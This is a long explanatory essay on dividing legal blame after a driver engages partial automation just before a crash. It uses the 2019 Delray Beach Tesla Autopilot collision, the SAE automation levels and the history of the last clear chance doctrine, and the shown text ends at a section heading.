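# Apportioning blame when a human hands control to an AI moments before harm

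## What happens when a driver hands control to a machine seconds before a crash?

Apportioning blame means dividing responsibility for a harm among the parties who helped cause it. When a person and an automated system share a task, those parties usually include the person who switched the system on and the company that made it. Most of the evidence comes from road crashes, because cars that steer themselves for part of a journey are common and their crashes produce data and lawsuits. Blame is hard to divide when the harm comes just after the handover, because the machine has only just taken over from the person. This happened in a fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, where investigators timed the sequence of events to a tenth of a second.

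### The Delray Beach crash

At 6:17 that morning, Jeremy Banner, aged 50, was driving a Tesla Model 3 south on US Highway 441. A truck with a semitrailer came out of a farm's access road on his right. Its driver slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, then began crossing the southbound lanes to turn north. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport crashes, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The car was traveling at 69 mph and the truck at about 11 mph. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof as it passed underneath, and coasted about 1,680 feet farther. Banner died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

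Seconds earlier Banner had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's package of driving aids. Its two main parts are adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. According to *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*, an Associated Press report on the board's final findings, Banner set the cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and turned on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car then steered itself for 9.9 seconds, or roughly 1,000 feet at 69 mph, and detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

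Tesla's own account was a little harsher on the driver. In a statement that Cook (2019) quoted in *Tesla's Autopilot was engaged before fatal Florida crash*, the company said that Banner removed his hands "immediately" after engaging Autopilot, and that he had not used it earlier in the drive. The board's figures put about 2.2 seconds between the start of Autosteer and the last force on the wheel. (The sensor registers turning force, so a hand resting lightly on the rim might not show up at all.)

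Neither Banner nor the car braked. Autopilot might have done so, but Tesla told the board that its vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat. The emergency braking system, which works whether or not Autopilot is on, might also have braked, but Tesla said its engineers had not designed it to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action (brief reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2020).

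The car also did not warn Banner to put his hands back on the wheel. Tesla said, according to the Associated Press, that the roughly eight seconds his hands were off the wheel were "too short to trigger a warning under the circumstances". That may well be true, and a driver warned at every brief release of the wheel would get annoyed and ignore the warnings. But the defence is awkward because it means that the system's check on inattention had not yet taken effect, and that a driver who let go soon after switching the system on could travel several hundred feet before getting a warning.

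### Who might answer for it

The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on automation. It said two other factors contributed to the crash: the design of Autopilot, which allowed a driver to disengage from the task, and Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. It also named as a contributor the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which had no method of verifying that makers built in suitable safeguards. In 2026, after investigating two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, the NTSB was still pointing to a lack of federal performance standards for such systems.

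The board's findings do not assign percentages of blame. It investigates to prevent future crashes, and being named in its statement of probable cause does not oblige anyone to pay. A court decides who must pay, and it considers a slightly different list of parties. It may add FirstFleet, the company that operated the truck, because an employer is generally liable for a driver's carelessness on the job. It may also add the car's owner, if that is someone other than the driver. Insurers cover most of these parties and often pay the damages. The regulator is usually not on the court's list, because American law makes it very hard to sue an agency for regulating too little.

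The operator is the person who engages, supervises or can override the system. In a car, this is the driver. The maker is the company that designs or sells the system and is usually legally responsible for its failures.

### Handover, takeover and override

Control can shift between operator and machine in more than one way, and each way raises its own argument about fault.

In a handover, a person passes control to an automated system. Banner handed over speed first, then steering. After a handover, the operator may be accused of giving the system control in a situation it could not manage, or of no longer watching once it had control. The maker may be accused of building a system that allowed the handover.

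In a takeover, by contrast, control passes from the system back to the driver. The driver may seize the wheel unprompted, or the system may prompt the driver to take over. Disputes over takeovers are usually about whether the driver had enough time, because someone who has been reading or daydreaming needs several seconds to grasp what is happening on the road. There was no takeover at Delray Beach, since Banner never reached for the controls and the car never prompted him to.

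An override is an input by the person that takes over part of what an engaged system is doing while the system continues the rest. If a driver using cruise control and automatic steering presses the accelerator, the driver controls the speed while the car keeps steering. After a crash, the driver and the manufacturer can each argue, with some justification, that the other was driving. Banner did not override the system. The Florida District Court of Appeal, in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), recorded that the car detected no input on the wheel, brake or accelerator in the final eight seconds, which makes the crash an unusually clear case of handover.

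SAE International, the engineers' association whose scale of driving automation regulators and lawyers have adopted, strongly discourages the term "control" in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It objects because the word's legal meaning can have little to do with its engineering meaning, and because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. This caution applies to the Delray Beach crash, where Banner handed over the steering and speed but, under Tesla's terms, was still responsible for watching the road.

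### Driver assistance and self-driving

The SAE scale is based on that distinction between moving the car and watching the road. It divides driving into tasks and specifies who is supposed to perform them at each level of automation.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backstop when the system reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
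| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road a person could drive | System | System |

Driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2, where the machine steers, controls speed or does both, but the person is still legally expected to watch the road. (SAE uses the phrase only for Level 1.) Self-driving covers Levels 3 to 5, where nobody needs to monitor the road as long as the system is running within its approved conditions. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to respond to a transition demand, a timed request to take control, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody responds. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US regulator NHTSA, describes the levels up to 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and says that from Level 3 the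 system drives. NHTSA also tells car buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention, and that Level 3 technology is not widely available.

Autopilot, as Banner used it, was a Level 2 system. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters more for blame than any other on the scale. Cars at both levels steer and control their own speed, and they can look identical from the driver's seat, but what is expected of the driver changes.

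The level is only an expectation. SAE International states that the maker assigns it according to what the feature was designed to do, and that no test can measure it. A driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. We can therefore use the scale to establish what Banner was supposed to be doing, but not whether it was reasonable to count on him to do it. SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal, so a maker cannot settle a lawsuit by citing the level.

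The NTSB cites good reason to doubt the expectation: decades of research, in aviation and other fields, found that people are poor at monitoring automation and prone to complacency. In one 2001 study it mentions, air traffic controllers became worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only watched. This research fits Delray Beach imperfectly, because the force on the wheel disappeared about two seconds after Banner turned on Autosteer, too soon for a long, uneventful drive on Autosteer to have worn down his attention. It looks more like he already trusted the system, perhaps because of earlier drives or what he had read about the car, though nobody can now ask him.

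### Operating conditions

Every system below Level 5 is designed for particular roads, speeds and weather, which its maker chooses. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". One system may be meant only for motorways in fair weather, another for a single campus at low speed.

Tesla intended Autosteer for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. Banner had to acknowledge a message stating those limits when he first activated the feature. The stretch of US 441 where he died had traffic crossing it from side roads, so it was outside those limits, but the car still let him turn Autosteer on.

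Under the SAE scheme, this was not a malfunction. At Level 2 the driver decides whether it is appropriate to engage the system, while at Levels 3 and 4 the system must allow engagement only within its operating conditions. A Level 3 feature with Autosteer's limits should therefore not have engaged on that road, but Autosteer was Level 2, so the decision was Banner's. The scale places the looser restriction on the less capable system because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching and can make up for a poor choice of road. That reasoning fails if the driver assumes the road is suitable because the system engaged.

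Tesla had nearly three years' notice of the hazard posed by crossing trucks. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes that crash as closely resembling the later one. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, recalled the board's finding that Tesla's sensors were not designed to identify the side of the truck. Four months after Brown's death, Levin added, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that improved radar would probably have detected the trailer. However, NHTSA also investigated the Williston crash and, as Automotive Fleet reported, did not consider the failure to brake a safety-related defect, because this type of emergency braking is meant to reduce rear-end collisions.

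### Negligence and product defect

Negligence is the usual legal claim after a crash, and it does not require that anyone meant harm. The injured side has to prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the injured person reasonable care, as all road users owe each other, and must have done less than a reasonable person would have. The harm must be of a foreseeable kind and must not have happened without the breach. There must also be an actual injury or loss.

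These steps are easy to apply to the truck driver. He owed a duty to traffic on the highway, he crossed in front of a car that was too close, and a man died. Because Banner was the victim, the law treats any carelessness on his part as contributory negligence, which once barred recovery altogether and now reduces it in most places. His speed shows why causation is a separate step. The Florida District Court of Appeal noted that he had set the cruise control fourteen miles an hour above the limit. That is a breach on its face, but it ought to affect the outcome only if a car at the legal speed would have avoided the trailer or hit it less hard. An inattentive driver might have died at the legal speed anyway.

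In a product defect claim under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. Courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in an individual item, such as a badly soldered sensor. A design defect is present in every item made to the plan, and many courts test for it by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have removed the danger. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they would not otherwise appreciate.

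Banner's family sued Tesla in August 2019, and his estate claimed negligence and strict liability. Much of the case concerned design and warnings. The estate alleged that the car lacked an effective automatic emergency brake, which cheaper cars already had, and that Tesla knew its system would not reliably avoid obstacles. According to the complaint, Banner believed his car was safer than one driven by a human because Tesla had claimed it was (Youn, 2019, *Tesla sued for 'defective' Autopilot in wrongful death suit of Florida driver*). Tesla answered that it had told him otherwise many times. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and could miss objects, particularly above 50 mph, and the display showed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel each time a driver engaged Autosteer.

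The two sides disagreed more about how Tesla should have handled a known limit than about what the car did. Tesla had stated the limit, "no cross-traffic", in a message. The estate argued that the software should have enforced it by restricting where Autosteer would start, and the NTSB made the same criticism. A warning is easy to add and leaves the driver free to use his judgement, but it works only if he remembers and obeys it. A restriction applies to every driver, including a careful one who would have used the system safely on that road. SAE's definition of "system failure" does not help here, because it excludes passing lapses caused by a Level 2 system's inherent design limitations. An engineer can therefore truthfully say that nothing failed, while a court may still have to decide whether it was acceptable to sell a system with that limitation.

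### The machine's share

*How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) states that robots are property without the legal status to sue or be sued, so an injured person has to sue an owner. In practice, any blame that seems to belong to the car must fall on its maker, its owner or an insurer. At Delray Beach the owner was the man who died, which left Tesla. Assigning 40 per cent of the fault to the automation therefore means assigning it to some company or person, and a court needs a reason why that company or person should bear it: a careless decision, a defective product, or a statute that makes them answerable.

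No jury calculated such a figure for Banner's death. An appeals court ruled in February 2025 that the estate could not seek punitive damages, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that a court filing of 7 July disclosed a confidential settlement with Tesla. Banner chose to hand control to the system on a road it was not suited to, and then did not monitor it. The system was the last to steer, and it kept to the lane until the car hit the trailer. Tesla had decided years earlier what the system could detect on that road and whether it could be switched on there. The case left open how much of the blame each of those choices should carry, and whether it should matter which came last.

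## What was the last clear chance rule?

For a century or more, common-law courts sometimes let the whole cost of an accident depend on which careless act came last. Under the rule they used, last clear chance, a careless claimant could still recover in full if the defendant had carelessly missed the last opportunity to avoid the harm. Judges developed it to soften an even blunter rule, which gave nothing at all to a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury. (English and Australian lawyers usually call it "last opportunity", and Canadian lawyers "ultimate negligence".)

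### The bar on careless claimants

Lawyers usually trace the blunter rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809. Butterfield was riding hard along a highway when he ran into an obstruction that Forrester had left across it. Although Forrester had been careless, Butterfield lost because a rider taking ordinary care would have seen the obstruction and avoided it.

*Last Clear Chance* (Fleming James, 1938) describes two ways to explain that result. On the older view, which the legal historian William Holdsworth called medieval, a man hurt by his own act has no complaint against anyone else, so the court must decide whose act led most directly to the injury. On the newer view, which arrived with the idea of negligence, people who want compensation for someone else's carelessness must have taken care themselves, and the timing doesn't matter. Butterfield would have lost on either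 view, because he was careless and was the last to be so.

Most English judges of the next thirty years ignored timing. In *Vanderplank v. Miller* (1828), a moving boat ran down another that lay at anchor with its whole crew below deck. The judge told the jury that the anchored boat's owners could not win if both sides had been careless, and James found no sign that it mattered who could have acted later. The jury still found for the owners. In *Raisin v. Mitchell* (1839), a jury awarded the claimant half his loss because both sides were at fault, and the Chief Justice let the verdict stand. This closely resembles the modern practice of dividing damages, but English courts did not build on it.

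### The donkey in the road

They built instead on *Davies v. Mann* (1842). According to the law report, which Whitney reproduces in *Davies v. Mann*, Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and turned it out onto a public highway, where it grazed at the roadside. Mann's wagon, drawn by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses. The wagon knocked the donkey down and ran over it, and the donkey died soon afterwards.

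The trial judge told the jury that it might well be illegal to leave a hobbled donkey on the highway, but that Davies could still win if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care. The jury awarded him 40 shillings. Mann's lawyer cited *Butterfield* to argue that neither side can sue when both are at fault, and asked for a new trial. The judges refused. Baron Parke reasoned that a careless claimant loses only if he could have avoided the consequences of the defendant's carelessness with ordinary care. Otherwise, he said, a driver could justify running over a man who had fallen asleep in the road.

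The court treated the driving as the "proximate cause", meaning the cause close enough to the harm to carry liability, because the driver still had time to slow down or steer round the donkey that Davies had already left in the road, unable to move. Later courts called earlier carelessness like Davies's a mere "condition" on which the later carelessness had acted.

This doesn't work well as an account of causation. James pointed out that the first act is often careless because a particular danger is likely. Leaving a hobbled donkey on a highway is careless because something may run it over, and when something does, the owner has helped to cause the harm he should have foreseen. In *Alford v. Magee* (1952), the High Court of Australia repeated an example from the textbook writer John Salmond that shows the same problem. Two careless drivers collide, and a passenger in one of the cars is hurt.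 Under the old bar, that car's driver could not recover from the other driver, because of his own carelessness, but his passenger could. His carelessness cannot have been a cause of the collision in one lawsuit and not in the other. *Davies* makes better sense as a decision about which of two careless people should bear a loss that both had caused.

Salmond gave the rule its best-known wording in a textbook first published in 1907. He wrote that when the carelessness of two people together causes an accident, only the one who had the last opportunity to avoid it by taking reasonable care is liable to the other, provided that person knew or should have known of the danger.

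### Helpless and inattentive claimants

American courts divided the cases more finely. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements that set out the common law. Its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers last clear chance in sections 479 and 480, which the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1978) dated to 1965. The sections differ in what the claimant could still have done just before the harm.

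Section 479 covers a helpless claimant, such as a driver stuck in a car that he has carelessly stalled on a railway line. He recovers if:

1. he had carelessly exposed himself to a risk of harm from the defendant's later carelessness;
2. immediately before the harm, he could not have avoided it by reasonable vigilance and care;
3. the defendant knew of his situation and had reason to realise the danger, or would have found out by keeping the lookout he owed the claimant; and
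4. the defendant still had an opportunity to avoid the harm and carelessly failed to use it.

Section 480 covers an inattentive claimant, who could have saved himself if he had been paying attention. A man strolling towards the same railway line with his nose in a newspaper would be one. He recovers only if:

1. the defendant actually knew of his situation;
2. the defendant realised, or had reason to realise, that he was inattentive and so unlikely to notice the danger in time; and
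3. the defendant, after that, carelessly failed to use an opportunity that still existed.

| Claimant | Defendant knew of the claimant's situation | Defendant only should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Helpless | Recovers in full | Recovers in full |
| Inattentive | Recovers in full, if the defendant had reason to realise he was inattentive | Recovers nothing |

The table assumes that the defendant could still have avoided the harm and carelessly failed to. Which row a claimant is in can decide whether they recover damages. In a 1981 case before the Court of Appeals of Tennessee, the trial judge had set damages at $12,218.85 after finding that the dead man was helpless. The appeal judges said his side clearly could not recover under section 480, so the award depended on whether the finding of helplessness was right.

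Not every state accepted the whole table. *Negligence Application of the Last Clear Chance Doctrine to Inattentive Defendants* describes a minority of states that required "discovered peril", under which even a helpless claimant lost unless the defendant had actually seen the danger. James put New York and Ohio in that group. By contrast, Missouri courts allowed even an inattentive claimant to recover from a defendant who should have seen him but did not, under what they called the humanitarian doctrine.

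A rule about the last chance does not easily explain why an inattentive claimant can win, because he often had the last chance himself. In one of James's examples, a deaf man walks towards a streetcar track without looking. The motorman watches him for a long time and sounds the gong, but is too slow-witted to realise that the man has not heard it. The car needs 40 feet to stop, but the man can stop at once, so he can still save himself after the motorman no longer can. Most American courts nevertheless let such a claimant recover. James thought that they were comparing faults without saying so, and had decided that ignoring a danger one has seen is worse than failing to notice it. That seems right, since timing alone cannot produce this result.

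### A chance lost before the emergency

Salmond's wording does not settle what should happen when the defendant would have had the last chance to avoid the harm, but had already lost it through earlier carelessness. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, considered this question in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach*, decided in July 1915 and usually cited from the 1916 law reports. An electric railway car had struck and killed Benjamin Sands at a level crossing. According to Casemine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, the jury found that Sands had been careless in not watching for traffic. The company had sent the car out with a defective brake, and the car was going too fast.

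Once Sands was in danger, the motorman could not stop in time. Under a strict reading of the last-opportunity test, Sands's estate would have lost because the company had no chance to avoid the collision at that point. The Privy Council nevertheless held the company fully liable. As James quoted the judgment, the company could not be better off for supplying "a bad brake but a good motorman" than for supplying a good brake and a careless motorman. Salmond later stated the general principle that a chance the defendant would have had, but for his own carelessness, counts as one he did have. He compared the company to a drunk cart driver who is asleep in the bottom of his cart when it collides.

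This result is attractive because it is hard to feel that the company deserved to escape liability. But courts did not apply the same reasoning to claimants. Many careless claimants had also deprived themselves of a later chance to avoid harm, and James could find no basis in the doctrine for treating the two sides differently. The High Court of Australia saw another problem. Once a court counts chances that a defendant should have had, it can describe many kinds of earlier carelessness as a lost chance, and the exception could eliminate the bar it was meant to qualify. Salmond tried to fit *Loach* into his rule, "with much hesitation", and concluded that the common law of contributory negligence was unsound.

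Most American courts refused to follow *Loach*. They reasoned that someone who does his best with the equipment he has commits no new wrong at that moment, however badly he behaved in getting into that position. The Restatement supports this view by requiring a "then existing" opportunity, which the Arizona Court of Appeals (1979) read as one that existed immediately before the harm. A company with a bad brake and an alert motorman would therefore probably have won in most of the United States, at least if its conduct fell short of recklessness.

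### Two faults too close to separate

*Loach* concerned a fault that came too early for the ordinary test. The House of Lords dealt with two faults that came close together in *Admiralty Commissioners v SS Volute (Owners), The Volute* (decided 1921, reported 1922), a case about a collision at sea. Lord Birkenhead said that a second careless act may follow so closely on the first, and be so mixed up with the situation the first created, that the party who was careless second can still point to the first act as part of the cause. He wanted judges to decide this broadly and by common sense, as a jury would, rather than by looking for the final error.

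Maritime courts already divided the loss when both ships were at fault, so the owners shared it if their faults could not be separated. On land, a claimant who could not separate his fault from the defendant's was still barred by the old rule of contributory negligence and got nothing.

*Alford v. Magee* shows how harsh that could be. Shortly before midnight on 5 October 1949, Leslie Alford rode his motorcycle out of a side street in a Melbourne suburb and collided with Kevin Magee's car. The events that mattered took two or three seconds. Alford died, and a jury awarded his widow and children £3,450 after the trial judge had explained the last opportunity rule at some length. The High Court upheld an order for a new trial. It said the judge should have told the jury that Magee must win if both men had been careless, because nobody could fairly say that Magee had an opportunity to avoid the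 collision that Alford lacked. In 1951 the state of Victoria passed a law that allowed courts to divide such losses, but it did not apply to this earlier collision.

The High Court added that the last opportunity rule would seldom suit a collision between two fast vehicles. A court can sensibly say that a driver had a chance to avoid a donkey, or a pedestrian he had been watching for some time. Similarly, the Arizona Court of Appeals (1980) cited an Idaho decision that there was no last clear chance where the danger became apparent only six or seven tenths of a second before the accident. James noted that courts commonly allowed a defendant a normal person's reaction time, perhaps a second. Neither decision sets a minimum number of seconds, though, and whether a gap of five or ten seconds is long enough would be open to dispute.

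### Last and worst

Even when a court could identify the last chance, the rule left one party with the entire loss, although both had been careless. The old bar put that loss on the claimant, and last clear chance moved it to the defendant. Malcolm MacIntyre, a Canadian legal scholar, objected to this. By the time he published *The Rationale of Last Clear Chance* (1940), several legislatures had passed statutes that let courts divide a loss between the parties. He expected these statutes to end the rule, but they did not do so quickly. Fifteen years later, in *Last Clear Chance After Thirty Years Under the Apportionment Statutes*, he complained that the common law had turned the scales of justice into a see-saw.

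James's main objection was that the last person to be careless need not be the most careless. He imagined a pedestrian, lost in thought, whose path slowly converges with that of a streetcar while the motorman is counting fares. In Connecticut, the pedestrian would win full damages only if the motorman could still have prevented the accident after the pedestrian entered the streetcar's path. If the motorman's last chance came an instant earlier, the pedestrian would get nothing, even though the motorman was just as inattentive.

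Worse, the defendant could sometimes escape liability by being more careless. If the streetcar was slow and had good brakes, a motorman who failed to look had missed a real chance to stop, and the company paid. If the car was also speeding, or had no working brakes, looking would have done no good, and the company might pay nothing. James noticed that a company could therefore hurt its own case by exaggerating how slow its car was and how well it braked, because this might prove that it had had a last clear chance. But a well-advised company could avoid this mistake, and a claimant with a good case should not have to depend on the company making it.

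James suspected, though he admitted he could not prove it, that juries ignored most of what judges told them about last chances and gave a careless claimant somewhat less money. If he was right, the doctrine's practical harm came when judges decided whether a claimant could go before a jury at all and whether to overturn a verdict. Statistics from New York suggested that juries found for claimants in about three in four verdicts, so reaching a jury mattered a great deal. Whether a claimant did so could depend on evidence about speeds and distances that had little to do with who had behaved worse.

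The best defence of the rule is that having the last chance to prevent harm is often a decent sign of being more at fault. The legal scholar Francis Bohlen distinguished a lack of "pre-caution" from a lack of "caution in the crisis". A person taking precautions has to guess at dangers that may never arise, while a person in the crisis faces a particular danger and may need only to brake. James accepted that most people find carelessness in the crisis more blameworthy. The High Court of Australia gave a similar justification that did not depend strictly on who acted last. It reasoned that sometimes the defendant was so much better placed than the claimant, as "master of the situation", that it would be unfair to hold the claimant responsible for his own harm.

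This is a good argument for Davies, and for anyone hit by a driver who saw them in time to avoid them. It also has to be judged against the law of the time, under which Davies would otherwise have received nothing. But the argument depends on the later party having had a materially better opportunity to avoid the harm, and it weakens as the gap between the two faults shrinks or if the later party never saw the danger. It also doesn't explain why a defendant who was somewhat more to blame should pay for everything.

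### Where the rule survives

Last clear chance matters most where a claimant's own carelessness would otherwise bar any recovery. In the United States, that is still the rule in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, though the District makes an exception for pedestrians and cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles. Nearly everywhere else, including Florida, where Jeremy Banner died, courts reduce the damages by a percentage instead.

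In Canada, last clear chance remained in use after the end of the contributory negligence bar that had made it necessary. Every common-law province passed a statute allowing courts to divide losses, but when *Avoiding Last Clear Chance* appeared, only two had expressly abolished the rule. A court that still applied it could hold one party solely to blame instead of dividing the loss. Quebec, whose civil law comes from France, had accepted shared fault in 1899 and never needed the bar or last clear chance.

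In all these places the rule applies between a careless claimant and the defendant he is suing. It does not govern how a court divides responsibility between two defendants who have together injured a bystander. If Mann's wagon had swerved round the donkey and hit a careful passer-by, she could have sued Davies for leaving the donkey there and Mann for his servant's driving, and Davies could not have escaped liability merely because the driver had the later chance. Courts have occasionally used the idea to decide which defendant should finally bear the cost. James cited a 1923 Colorado case in which one wrongdoer, having paid an innocent third person, recovered the money from another who had had the last clear chance.

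## If the machine had the last chance, does the blame move to its maker?

The last clear chance doctrine can move the loss from a careless driver to the maker of an automated system, but only if a court treats choices the maker made years earlier as if they were made in the last few seconds. The Privy Council took roughly this approach to a railway company in *Loach*, and most American courts refused to follow it. The Delray Beach crash makes a good test because investigators timed it closely and because the careless driver was also the victim, so his estate would be the claimant and Tesla the defendant. The question is hypothetical in Florida, where courts now divide damages by percentage, but a court in Alabama or Virginia could still face it.

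### The latest useful moment

The rule applies only if somebody could still have prevented the crash after the handover. At 69 mph (30.8 metres per second), the car was about 380 m from the trailer when Banner set the cruise control and about 305 m away when he turned on the automatic steering.

A car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. With hard braking at 7 m/s², that comes to 30.8² ÷ 14, or about 68 m. The car was covering 68 m every 2.2 seconds, so a system that braked at full force with no delay could have started 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped short of the trailer. If Banner took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have gone another 46 m before the brakes came on, so he had to notice the truck at least 3.7 seconds before impact.

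| Seconds before impact | Distance from the trailer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 380 m | Banner sets the cruise control |
| 9.9 | 305 m | Banner turns on Autosteer |
| 7.7 | 237 m | Last force on the wheel |
| 3.7 | 114 m | Latest moment for a person to notice the truck and stop |
| 2.2 | 68 m | Latest moment for an ideal system to brake and stop |

These figures assume a dry, level road, a steady 69 mph until the brakes came on, and full braking force at once. Real brakes take a moment to build up pressure, and reaction times vary widely. With the one-second reaction time that James mentions, the driver's limit moves from 3.7 seconds to 3.2. At the 55 mph speed limit, the braking distance would have been about 43 m. A driver who noticed the truck 3 seconds out would have braked too late to stop, but would have hit the trailer at about 39 mph instead of 69.

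The calculation gives the last moment when reacting would have helped, not the moment when the truck became a visible threat. If the trailer was the usual 53 feet long, its midpoint was some 13 m behind the truck's front bumper, and at 11 mph the truck would have covered that distance in about 2.7 seconds. Its front therefore probably reached Banner's path less than three seconds before impact. A driver who waited until the truck blocked his lane would have been too late to stop, so he had to react while it was still rolling past its stop sign. The NTSB, which had video of the crossing from a security camera and from the car, thought an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

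So both the driver and an ideal system still had a chance to prevent the harm after the handover. The driver's chance ended 1.5 seconds before the system's, and the whole difference is the reaction time allowed for the driver.

### Inattentive, then helpless

Under the Restatement, a helpless claimant could recover more easily than an inattentive one. Banner was first inattentive, then helpless. Until 3.7 seconds before impact, he could have saved himself by looking at the road. After that he could no longer stop in time, although the trailer was still more than 100 m ahead. James noted that a claimant can become helpless before he reaches the path of danger, once ordinary care can no longer keep him out of it.

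The estate's case is strongest for the next 1.5 seconds, when Banner was helpless but an ideal system could still have stopped the car. A defendant who could have saved a helpless claimant is liable if he knew or should have known of the danger. For the earlier seconds, when Banner was only inattentive, the estate would have to show that the defendant actually knew of his situation and had reason to realise he was not paying attention. The car registered no force on the wheel, which is some evidence of inattention, but a driver can take his hands off the wheel and still watch the road.

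It is doubtful that 1.5 seconds is a "clear" chance. In *Jones v. Knutson*, where the outcome depended on a split second, a judge who disputed the main opinion complained that some courts had let "clear" mean something close to "highly improbable". A human driver can barely react in 1.5 seconds, but a computer can do a great deal, so a court would have to decide whose reaction time to use. Using the human's would let the maker escape responsibility for chances that only a machine could take. But if the court used the machine's, the machine would have the last chance in nearly every crash, simply because it reacts faster than the human.

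### What a machine can know

Nobody at Tesla knew about the truck while Banner was approaching it. When a motorman sees a man on the track, courts can treat the railway as having seen him, because the motorman is its employee. Software is not an employee, so a court would have to decide whether the car's sensor data counts as the company's knowledge.

The easiest case is a system that identifies a truck across its lane and still fails to brake. It seems fair to treat the identification as knowledge, because the maker built the system to act on such information and chose what it would do. The case is harder if the maker built the system to detect crossing trucks but it missed one. A person should see what a reasonable person would see, but software has no agreed equivalent standard. A court might compare the system with its maker's specification, with rival systems or with an attentive human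 driver, and each comparison could give a different answer. If the maker never built the system to detect crossing trucks, it is hard to find any lapse at the time of the crash.

The Delray Beach crash does not fit neatly into any of these cases. The Associated Press reported inconsistent tracking, so the system may have detected the truck briefly and then lost it. The emergency braking is easier to classify, because Tesla said it had not designed that system for crossing traffic. In a state that required discovered peril, the estate would probably need to prove more than a brief detection.

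James discussed an older parallel to a system that was never built to detect the danger. A driver who looks carefully but cannot see because his headlights are poor does nothing wrong at that moment, though he may have been careless earlier in not fitting better ones. Fowler Harper, whose 1933 treatise James quoted, thought such a driver should still be liable, because anyone with a duty to look out must have the equipment to do it. But he would excuse a driver who saw the danger and did everything he could with bad brakes. James saw no basis for the distinction. He argued that if the law requires people to see what a reasonable person would have seen, it should also require them to avoid what a reasonable person would have avoided.

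Harper's distinction would help Banner's estate, since the car had good brakes and poor detection, but it is difficult to apply to software. An engineer could make emergency braking ignore crossing trucks by designing the system not to detect them, or by designing it to detect them but not brake. Under Harper's view, the maker might be liable for the first design and not the second, although the car would hit the trailer either way.

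### Bad brakes and software that worked

The Restatement also requires a "then existing" opportunity that the defendant carelessly failed to use. The brakes could have stopped the car from 68 m away, but whether the system had an opportunity to use them depends on what "could have" means for a computer program.

The law readily assumes that a person could have acted differently. James asked why courts considered a claimant's helplessness but ignored a defendant's inability to change his own slow wits. He answered that people generally think a confused or lazy man could act if he chose to, and that determinism had never had much influence on the law. Nobody thinks this way about a program, because it will generally do the same thing again given the same code and sensor data. Saying that Autopilot could have braked therefore means that Tesla could have written it differently, and Tesla's opportunity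 to do that was before the crash.

This brings the case close to *Loach*, where the company had sent out a tram with a defective brake and its motorman could not stop in time. The Supreme Court of Canada later described such a fault as one that comes before the claimant's own carelessness, disables the defendant and continues to have effect afterwards. A decision to sell a system that does not reliably detect crossing traffic fits that description very well. If a court refuses to follow *Loach*, the same awkward result arises. A maker that builds in detection of crossing trucks, but whose system occasionally fails to use it, had a last chance and might pay in full, while a maker that leaves the feature out had no such chance and might pay nothing.

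But the tram's brake was defective even by the company's own standard, while Autosteer worked as Tesla had designed it. The Florida District Court of Appeal reasoned that Tesla was not responsible for leaving out a feature that nobody had developed and that its advertising had never promised. The court was deciding whether the estate could seek punitive damages, which in Florida require conduct comparable to criminal manslaughter, so its reasoning does not settle ordinary negligence. If the court is right, the missing feature is more like a brake nobody had yet invented than a defective one. The trial judge, whose order the appeal court reversed, had also criticised Tesla for not restricting the system to limited-access highways. That omission seems a better comparison with *Loach*, because the restriction would not have required the car to detect trucks any better, only to disable Autosteer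 on roads where trucks cross.

The analogy is also weaker because of who was hurt. Benjamin Sands, who died in *Loach*, had nothing to do with running the tram. Banner was partly in Sands's position and partly in the motorman's, and he had accepted a message describing the system's limit. A careless pedestrian hit by a car on Autopilot would be much closer to Sands.

### The driver who disabled himself

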